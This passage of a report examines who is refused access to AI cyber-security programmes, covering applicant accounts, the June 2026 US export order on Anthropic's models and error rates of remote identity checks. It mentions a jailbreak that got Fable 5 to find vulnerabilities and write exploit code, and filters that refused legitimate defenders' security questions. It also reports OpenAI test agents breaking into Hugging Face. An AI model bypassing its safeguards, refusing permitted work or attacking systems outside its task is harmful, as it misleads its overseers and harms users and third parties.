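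The published rules also don't show how reviewers use their discretion. OpenAI lists the factors it considers without saying how much each one counts. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence is far more specific, but a reviewer still has to judge whether a redacted test report is convincing. Under the same published rules, refusal rates could differ widely between two companies, or from one month to another at a single company.

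Practice can also be looser than the written rules, as when OpenAI makes an exception for an individual or a firm signs Anthropic's attestation about background checks without having done any. It can be stricter too, because the rules let Anthropic turn down a firm that has supplied everything on its list.

To measure exclusion, a company would have to publish the number of applications and refusals for each tier, separating individuals from organisations and failed identity checks from decisions about trust. These figures would still leave out people like Ines at Google, who cannot apply, and anyone who decided not to buy a security key for an application that might fail.

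## Reports from people accepted and refused by AI access programmes

The companies do not publish their refusals, so most of what outsiders know about refusals comes from applicants who wrote about their own experience. One account can show that a kind of exclusion happens, but not how often. Many accounts also leave out the facts needed to judge whether the company made a mistake.

### A refusal nobody could explain

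*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a researcher whom OpenAI refused and Anthropic approved. The researcher works in security for a company in the Forbes top 100 and wanted OpenAI's looser restrictions for personal research outside that job. They tried to verify four or five times, and each time the web page prompted them to try again. OpenAI's staff replied in the forum that the programme allowed no retries or appeals and that support could neither override nor explain the result.

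The staff replies confirm that the complaint was real and that OpenAI would not reconsider. Only the researcher's own account supports the claims about their job and membership of Anthropic's programme. Two details suggest that a fault caused the rejection. A colleague on the same team was accepted after a few tries on different devices, and the researcher had first applied by mistake through the route for organisations. If that application confused OpenAI's records, this was a false rejection.

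The researcher's claim to have passed Persona's identity check may be weaker than it sounds. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes another applicant, who saved the data exchanged between their browser and OpenAI during the check. OpenAI's records listed the account as eligible both before and after the check, but marked the verification as failed. Persona's final screen had told the applicant only that they had completed the form. The applicant pointed out that completing the form is not the same as passing, and that an eligible account doesn't guarantee a successful check. They asked OpenAI to compare Persona's final result with its own record, but support staff kept replying that they could not change the decision. Other people who believe they passed Persona's check may have seen the same screen.

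The comparison with Anthropic is also uncertain, because the researcher doesn't make clear whether Anthropic approved them personally or through their employer. If it was through the employer, Anthropic judged a large company's security staff, while OpenAI judged a private individual.

### Approvals that disappeared

On 19 August 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme began reporting that they had lost access without warning. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* contains more than half a dozen such reports. An OpenAI staff member replied that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. OpenAI wrote "This was our error" on its help page.

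OpenAI clearly made a mistake, but its explanation does not specify what the mistake was. The company wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. The fault may have cancelled valid approvals, or it may have approved people who did not meet the requirements, and OpenAI removed their access when it found out. The second reading fits the order of events in OpenAI's sentence a little better. It also fits the reports of users who said how long they had held access. Their answers ranged from one day to "more than a month", as one would expect if a batch of recent approvals had gone wrong, but too few people gave dates for this to be strong evidence.

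If the fault cancelled valid approvals, people who then failed the second check were probably wrongly rejected. If it had let in people who did not qualify, some of them may never have been eligible under OpenAI's rules, though they could still be honest researchers.

Either way, the remedy did not work for several of them. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, support staff told one user that the new refusal was a "definitive eligibility result" and that they could not restore the earlier approval. Another user failed the check three times, after which the page would not let them start it again. Others could not start it even once. Nobody in these threads reported regaining access, although people who did would have had little reason to come back and say so.

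Members also lost approval for ordinary administrative reasons. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported that OpenAI had emailed them on 7 July to say it had withdrawn their access only because they no longer had an eligible paid plan. The user bought a plan and resubmitted the identity documents that OpenAI had previously accepted, but verification failed repeatedly. They cancelled the subscription and moved to Claude because Anthropic had approved them.

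A programme member since April reported that their work account could not use Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI was about to make compulsory. Support suggested a personal account instead, so they created one, but they failed Persona's identity check. OpenAI's help page confirms that the setting is unavailable to accounts managed by an employer. A user in another thread wrote that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts, which would explain the failure, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

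Repeat checks give a system more chances to reject someone wrongly. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2% of honest people, and a member has to take it four times because of a lapsed subscription, a new account and a company error. The member would have about an 8% chance of failing at least once if the results were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, since a document that scans well once will usually scan well again. But a programme that treats each failure as final will wrongly exclude more members over time than the error rate for a single check suggests.

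### Trouble before any decision, and after it

One applicant in the same forum thread had lived in Estonia since birth but held Russian citizenship. They had paid €94 for a security key and subscribed to a $100 plan to qualify. Persona's software then rejected every photograph of their Estonian residence card, in daylight and indoors, with the message "Couldn't verify photos". This was a false rejection if the software is meant to read that card, and otherwise the result of an undisclosed rule. The failure came at the photography stage, before any judgement of the applicant, so nothing in the account suggests that citizenship caused it.

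Complaints about applications rarely come from people who were too discouraged to apply, but another user in the thread described a similar exclusion. The user paid £90 a month, and OpenAI's filters often flagged their attempts to audit their own code. After OpenAI refused their application, they became afraid to ask ChatGPT about security at all in case the company closed their account. That fear could keep a lawful user from getting even the ordinary defensive help that OpenAI offers everyone.

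In the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's April announcement, one commenter said that completing the verification had unlocked nothing in the company's models. The commenter gave no details, and a delay in switching on access could explain the report. A company would still include that person in its count of verified users.

### People who got in

The practitioner whose question about Git triggered Anthropic's filter received approval within ten days of being blocked. Anthropic introduced the filter with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and on 26 April the practitioner published *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, which includes a picture of the approval email.

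AppSec Santa, a newsletter about software-security tools, describes how its writer asked Claude for help understanding malicious code that someone had slipped into a popular software package. Claude refused. The writer applied to Anthropic at noon one day in May, describing their one-person research practice and linking to published work on the attack, and was approved at 3:27 that afternoon. The writer then asked much the same question and got a technical explanation. The filter had wrongly blocked a defender, and verification corrected the error. This is the writer's own account, with the original question reconstructed from memory.

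Fintable, a small firm, published its approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), dated 2 September. Anthropic told the firm that it would no longer block dual-use work such as basic penetration testing by default. The approval covered one account and the uses Fintable had described. The email is better evidence than a press release, but it does not include the application date, so it does not show how long Fintable waited.

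OpenAI's programme also has members who are satisfied with it. Liu, in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, recalls joining because OpenAI's models kept blocking security work. When OpenAI told members to add a physical security key, Liu wrote a guide to setting one up. The new rule was a chore for Liu, but it put the member with the work account at risk of losing access.

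Anthropic granted all three of these approvals before it split the programme into tiers on 6 October, so a firm like Fintable might find the same application harder today.

AppSec Santa's writer suspected that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to an organisation, such as published research, conference talks or a firm with customers. The evidence was a handful of early members who had announced their acceptance, and firms that make such announcements are likely to have a public profile already. Anthropic's later rules support part of the theory, because they favour evidence that Anthropic can check in public sources. A tester whose clients insist on secrecy has less public work to cite than an equally skilled colleague who speaks at conferences.

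Anthropic, like OpenAI, has drawn complaints. Andre Boyle published a Medium post whose headline calls the Cyber Verification Program broken and urges the security community to say so. PulseAugur's *Researcher finds Anthropic's AI cyber verification program flawed*, an automated summary of the post, repeats the criticism without giving an example. It is unclear from the headline whether Boyle objects to the rules, to a mistaken refusal or to the conditions that put people off applying.

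### What the member lists are worth

The participants that companies name publicly are mostly large organisations. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists 16 early participants in OpenAI's programme. Seven are banks or asset managers, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others are big technology or security companies. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partners that use its models to protect their own customers. They include Accenture, IBM, three of the largest accounting firms and only a couple of specialist testing companies. Five organisations are on both lists.

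Lists like these could come from a company that preferred big spenders, or from one that approved thousands of small firms and named only the famous ones in its publicity. VPNCentral also reports that OpenAI had set aside $10 million in credits for security work, and that smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep were among the first recipients.

Anthropic does not publish a list of members of its verification programme. Secure.com, a security vendor, tried to compile one from companies' announcements and published the results in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, which also announced its own acceptance. It found members in seven kinds of security business, especially those that find weaknesses in software and rank them for repair. Secure.com acknowledges that this pattern may reflect which companies chose to announce their membership.

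Firms have a commercial reason to announce acceptance. Escape, another vendor, advertised joining both companies' programmes in the same month, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a third vendor's acceptance as business news. Secure.com told customers that Anthropic's vetting was an independent verification of how Secure.com operates. A vendor refused by Anthropic would have good reason to keep quiet, and a freelancer with nothing to sell would have little reason to issue a press release, so the announcements can't show how firms fare compared with individuals.

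### Counts without a denominator

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026) gives the most informative official count: thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The company's target in April was hundreds of teams, so by this measure the programme has grown well past it. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the average organisation or workspace has fewer than five users. That could mean many small teams, or large companies that give access to only a few people each. OpenAI gives no breakdown by size and does not say whether the total includes individuals who verified on their own.

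Fewer organisations had access to Anthropic's stronger model, Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported a total of about 200 in June. The new organisations came from 15 countries and from industries such as power and healthcare, but Anthropic declined to name them.

OpenAI doesn't seem to intend to shed small customers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes its researcher Fouad Matin telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," although the first users of the more permissive model had to come from vetted groups. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, community banks, nonprofits and others with small security budgets. The subsidy makes access cheaper for defenders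 who already qualify, but it doesn't lower the cost of checking freelancers or give them a route into Daybreak Red.

Neither these figures nor the complaints show what share of applicants the companies refuse. For example, 20 refused people would complain on a forum if 10,000 people applied, OpenAI refused 1% of them and one in five of those refused complained. The same number would complain if 400 people applied, OpenAI refused half of them and one in ten of those refused complained.

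The complaints are also weak evidence of which company is more lenient. Several people on OpenAI's forum wrote that Anthropic had approved them, but a forum for OpenAI's customers attracts the people OpenAI turned away. Someone Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted would have little reason to post there. A fair comparison would need people who had applied to both companies, chosen without regard to the outcome.

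Reports of waiting times have the same weakness. Anthropic's published target for its lowest tier is two days, and approved applicants report waiting from a few hours to a few days. But these accounts leave out people who are still waiting, and Anthropic says high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. It would be more useful to know the median wait and how long the slowest tenth of applicants wait.

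### Figures that would settle it

Refusal counts for each tier would help, but they would not show how many refusals were mistakes, because a high refusal rate could mean that many attackers had applied. A company could estimate this by having experienced staff review a random sample of refused applicants in depth. If 30 of 200 turned out to be genuine professionals who met the published rules, about 15% of refusals were mistakes, give or take five percentage points. The company would have to sample from everyone it refused, because the people who ask for a second review are not typical of the whole group.

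OpenAI could use its existing records to publish how many members lost access in August, how many reapplied, how many got back in and why the rest were refused. If the original approvals were sound, the share of reapplicants who were refused although their circumstances had not changed would measure how often the checks give inconsistent results. Anyone refused because of a requirement OpenAI had added since the first approval would need to be counted separately.

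Companies could also report how many people abandon an application, and at which step. If many quit when individuals are required to buy a security key, that would suggest cost deterred them, while many quitting at the request for a passport would suggest privacy concerns. These figures would miss people who never open the application page. To find them, a researcher would have to survey a defined group, such as holders of a recognised penetration-testing certificate, and ask all of them whether they had wanted access, applied and succeeded.

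## Government pressure and exclusion by nationality in 2026

AI companies do not publish the figures that would show why they refuse people. But in June 2026 the US government made it unlawful for Anthropic to serve one category of customer without a licence, and the company had to respond in public. The episode works as a natural experiment because the penalty for serving some customers changed while the customers themselves did not.

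### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person lived. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

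According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company switched both models off for every customer that night and left its older models running.

Ordinary identity checks would not have shown which users the letter covered, even if every user had already passed one. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. A foreign passport isn't enough to identify these users either, because export controls don't treat lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic knew which organisations were using Mythos 5, but the letter also covered those organisations' foreign staff.

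Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed that difficulty for some customers. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then had to check only whether an organisation was on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

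| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list |
| From 1 July | Public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with others to follow |

### What set off the order

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Amazon's researchers used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

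The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

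If Anthropic was right, the order cut foreigners off from only one of several sources of the same ability. But Anthropic's test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* describes a more serious problem, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress only that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

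Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that the company had given the government its justification by advertising how dangerous its product was. Any provider that explains its access checks by citing the harm its model could do takes the same risk.

### The legal grounds

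Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had often used them to block chip sales to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

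Lawyers questioned whether these powers were broad enough to support the letter. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run their own copy, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The letter treated remote use as an export, although Commerce had advised in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked it.

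The letter also went far beyond the danger described in its legal grounds. It covered every foreign person worldwide, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented but describes such letters as routine.

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

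Rozenshtein finds the government's legal authority plausible, partly because export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for building an attack tool might count as such information. The case for banning all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards could block such instructions, which was the fact in dispute.

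No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion told the court that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported, and asked for the order to be set aside. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No ruling therefore prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter.

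Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but it sued only the government. Anthropic could therefore be prosecuted for serving a prohibited user, while Legion did not sue it for cutting off legitimate ones.

### How far the parallel with banks goes

In the keep-or-drop calculation, the letter raised *L* only for foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't identify them, so the increase applied to every user who might be foreign. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had blocked all foreign internet addresses and 1 in 100 of the remaining users was still a foreign national. If serving each of them risked a $100,000 penalty, the expected loss would average $1,000 per user, more than four times what someone on a $20 monthly plan pays in a year. A company in that position might block all 100 users, 99 of them Americans, because it couldn't tell which one was foreign.

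Anthropic cut off foreigners because it was ordered to. It also cut off Americans, though no order required this, because it could not tell them apart from foreigners in time. The exclusion of Americans is closer to de-risking, in which banks drop a whole category of customers because finding the safe ones costs too much.

When the Somali-American money transmitters lost their bank accounts, Treasury said that no agency had asked for the closures, but in June 2026 a department set the terms in writing. The transmitters also brought their banks little income, whereas Anthropic gave up revenue from all customers of two new models, including its largest customers, less than two weeks after filing to sell shares to the public. The penalty outweighed any profit, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic drops small customers because they bring in too little money.

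Banks had years to build ways of sorting their customers, while Anthropic had only a few hours. With six months' notice, it might have collected proof of nationality and excluded only foreigners. The government's supporters would add that Anthropic had a chance to avoid the shutdown by fixing the jailbreak first.

Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide within a day of the controls ending, much faster than banks return to a country that leaves the international grey list. But Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, an automated filter that Anthropic had trained, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so the episode still affected honest users after they regained access, even though Anthropic considered the original jailbreak minor.

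Access to an older model, Mythos Preview, suggests how Anthropic behaved where the order was less clear. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that at least some partners kept the Preview during the ban, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned that it could not have the access Anthropic had promised. According to Techzine, the order did not explicitly mention the Preview, though a careful lawyer might have read the letter's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" to include it. If the order covered the Preview, Anthropic was complying. Otherwise, it excluded a foreign agency that it could lawfully have served, as many banks do when rules are unclear. The company has not explained its criteria.

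### Government approval of partners

The US government influenced who used the strongest models both before and after an executive order of 2 June. The order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who may use it first.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

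Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". In the same announcement, OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them, and said that it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a general release, which followed.

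The public knows little about why particular organisations were given access. Anthropic described the recipients on the government's first Mythos 5 list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* quotes John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, complaining that "no one knows how these companies are picked". Under Anthropic's own rules, a refused firm can at least compare itself with a published list of evidence.

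Government approval could also make refusals spread, because two AI companies that defer to the same officials could both refuse a customer those officials doubt, much as the federal lending maps of the 1930s coordinated exclusion by many lenders. There is no sign so far that officials used one company's list to draw up the other's.

The government's role continued beyond the export controls. In August, Anthropic was still extending Mythos access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", and US officials now help review applications for its highest tier.

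### Complaints from Europe and India

Foreign governments had been asking for Mythos since Anthropic first released it to about 50 organisations in April. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said in a speech that month that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). According to The Next Web, the central bank then urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker with the model unless they had it too.

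In India, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat from the model unprecedented, and officials told banks to secure their systems. The government also opened talks with Anthropic about access, ThePrint reported. Indian defenders were preparing for attacks that used the model without being able to examine it.

Some of the resistance to wider access came from the US government. The Next Web reported that the administration had opposed giving Mythos to more civilian organisations while the National Security Agency kept using it. Anthropic expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times report that names 15 of them: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, Switzerland, India, Japan, South Korea and seven EU members.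 NATO and ENISA also gained access.

No African or Latin American country is among those 15. Anthropic's criterion may explain some of this, since the company chose organisations whose software is so widely used that an attack could be catastrophic. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion directs a scarce resource to where a breach would do most harm, so it leaves out a small country's water company, however trustworthy that company is. Anthropic said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

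A country's admission did not guarantee access for its industry. Fewer than ten Indian organisations got access, and the country's large IT services companies were not among them, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*.

Ten days after the expansion, the export order removed access for these allies. The EU lost the access Anthropic had offered it only days before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost the models while it was evaluating them. Chatham House argues that shutting out such institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared emergency. The order was meant to contain the danger from these models, but it may have made that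 danger harder to measure.

Access for foreigners also returned more slowly, at least partly because Anthropic had to agree each expansion with officials. When the controls ended, only American organisations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the rest. India was still seeking the model in July. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that its electronics ministry had meanwhile begun to test critical code with other advanced models and was speeding up work on Indian ones. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued for European AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

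### Lawsuits, investigations and reporting duties

Lutnick lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for future models. He warned that he could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process.

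Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions, though it was made in a letter rather than imposed by statute. In Takáts's model, heavy penalties for failing to report lead banks to report everything. An AI company that could lose its best product over one unreported incident has a similar reason to report too much, or to drop customers whose activity is hard to interpret.

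California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. According to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Checks on customers would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were part of OpenAI's own test. But if a court holds a developer liable for foreseeable harm, someone harmed by a customer the developer failed to vet could sue next. That possibility raises *L* even before any judgment.

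The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Stricter identity checks would help a company defend its safeguards, but would add to its privacy obligations by leaving it responsible for more passports and selfies.

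State laws make incidents harder to keep quiet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so such a fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. The duty to disclose probably matters more, since a report could prompt lawsuits or another letter from Commerce. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 and will require independent audits from 2028.

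### Whether any law requires identity checks

None of these state laws requires an AI company to identify its users, and the federal arrangement for new models is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google check the users of their cyber programmes by choice. The June order came closest to a legal requirement in the United States. It did not mention passports, but for 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully serve anyone without knowing whether they were foreign. China has required providers of AI-generated content services to verify users' real identities since January 2023, when its rules on "deep synthesis" took effect.

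The identification rules that American banks follow are expensive, but a bank that follows them can show that it met a legal standard when a customer turns out to be a criminal. An AI company that has checked a researcher's passport, employer and published work has no legal standard by which to show that it did enough.

That uncertainty could lead more companies to check identities even without a new statute. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A company that adopted such controls could comply with a similar order without shutting out Americans, but it would also have a way to exclude foreigners.

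## Tests of how often identity checks go wrong

Any company that checks identities will turn away some people who are who they claim to be. US government agencies have tested how often this happens, mostly on vendors they did not name. At a single step of the check, the best systems reject fewer than 1 genuine person in 100. Over the whole process, the best system in the largest public test rejected about 1 in 10, and the worst rejected more than half.

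### Five steps, each with its own errors

A remote check has up to five steps. The applicant needs an identity document that the company accepts. Software examines a photograph of the document for signs of forgery, then compares the face on it with a selfie. It also tests whether the selfie shows a live person or a photograph, mask or generated video. Some checks end by searching watchlists, such as sanctions lists, for the applicant's name.

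An honest applicant has to pass all five steps, so the errors add up. If each step wrongly stopped 2% of honest applicants, and the failures were unrelated, about 9.6% would fail at least one. The total would be lower if the same people tended to fail several steps, for instance because of poor phone cameras, but it could not fall below 2%.

Attackers can choose which step to attack. Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged driving licence will pass the face match and the live-person test, and only has to beat the document check. Someone with a stolen passport has a genuine document but has to beat the other two tests. An extra step therefore stops only the attackers whose method it tests, while putting every honest applicant at some risk of rejection.

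### People without a usable document

OpenAI and Anthropic both require a government ID, which some people do not have. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, about half of them children. In the United States, the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement estimated in 2024 that 2.6 million adult citizens had no government photo ID and nearly 21 million had no current driving licence.

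Few professional security researchers are probably in the first group, because most have needed ID to work, bank or travel. They are more likely to have a document that the software cannot use. The Maryland researchers estimated that another 28.6 million Americans had a current licence that did not show both their present name and address. *Common Identity Verification Failures*, a guide from the US government's sign-in service, Login.gov, says the records it checks can take from a day to several months to reflect a change of name, address or phone number. Until they do, a researcher who has just married or moved can fail the check with a genuine licence.

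Errors also depend on which country issued the document. Persona (2025) acknowledges that a model might not recognise IDs from certain countries, and that IDs resembling paper can cause errors in software that detects paper copies.

### Document checks

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps of remote identity checks separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The document test used genuine IDs from Maryland and California and forgeries from a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven systems missed DHS's minimum standard for accepting genuine documents and five missed it for rejecting forgeries.

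| System | Genuine documents rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Most lenient to genuine documents | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Strictest | Above 97% | Above 10% |

The first two rows show the usual trade-off, in which a more lenient system rejects fewer honest people but accepts more forgeries. The third system was more likely to accept a forgery than a real licence. It accepted more than 10% of the fakes but fewer than 3% of the genuine documents.

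DHS did not name the vendors, but Microblink, the only one to meet every minimum standard, published the figures in the first row as its own. Checking IDs from two states is easier than checking the range of documents that an AI company receives, so a system that does well on Californian licences could still do badly on Estonian residence cards.

### Face matching

Face matching is much more reliable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests matching algorithms on large collections of existing photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the March 2026 update, which covered more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on photographs taken at borders failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs, at a setting that accepts only one impostor in a million.

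Vendors' algorithms also improve quickly. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported in January that Onfido, an identity-verification company owned by Entrust, rose from 289th to 178th in another category between two versions. A company that had not updated its software would still get the older version's errors. In a June talk, *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, listed the remaining causes of false rejection as very poor photographs, ageing over many years, children's faces and injury. Ageing matters for passports because the photograph can be ten years old.

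DHS tested 16 matching systems under more realistic conditions. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the systems compared phone selfies of 1,632 volunteers at a test centre in Maryland with their ID photographs. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Taking the selfie caused little trouble, but some systems failed to cut the face out of the photographed ID.

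In the tests, false matches by the median system were 11 times as common when the impostor belonged to the same demographic group as the cardholder, and only seven of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable level. A criminal buying a stolen passport would presumably pick one whose owner looked like them, so the higher rate is more realistic.

The rate of false matches also varies with where people were born. Grother reported results for young men using an algorithm by Innovatrics, one of the most accurate developers in NIST's tests. When the same match setting was used worldwide, the false match rate between men from the same part of the world ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. A company could tighten the setting to protect people in the worst-affected region from impostors, but it would then wrongly reject more genuine applicants everywhere.

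### Tests for a live person

DHS tested 18 systems that judge whether a selfie shows a live person. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something such as turn their head, and 12 were passive. Eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine people, but only one met the one for stopping fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

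The system from Paravision, an American face-recognition company, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of fakes. An active system from Idemia rejected 4.8% and accepted 3.3%, and took users 23 seconds on average. Another active system stopped every fake but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

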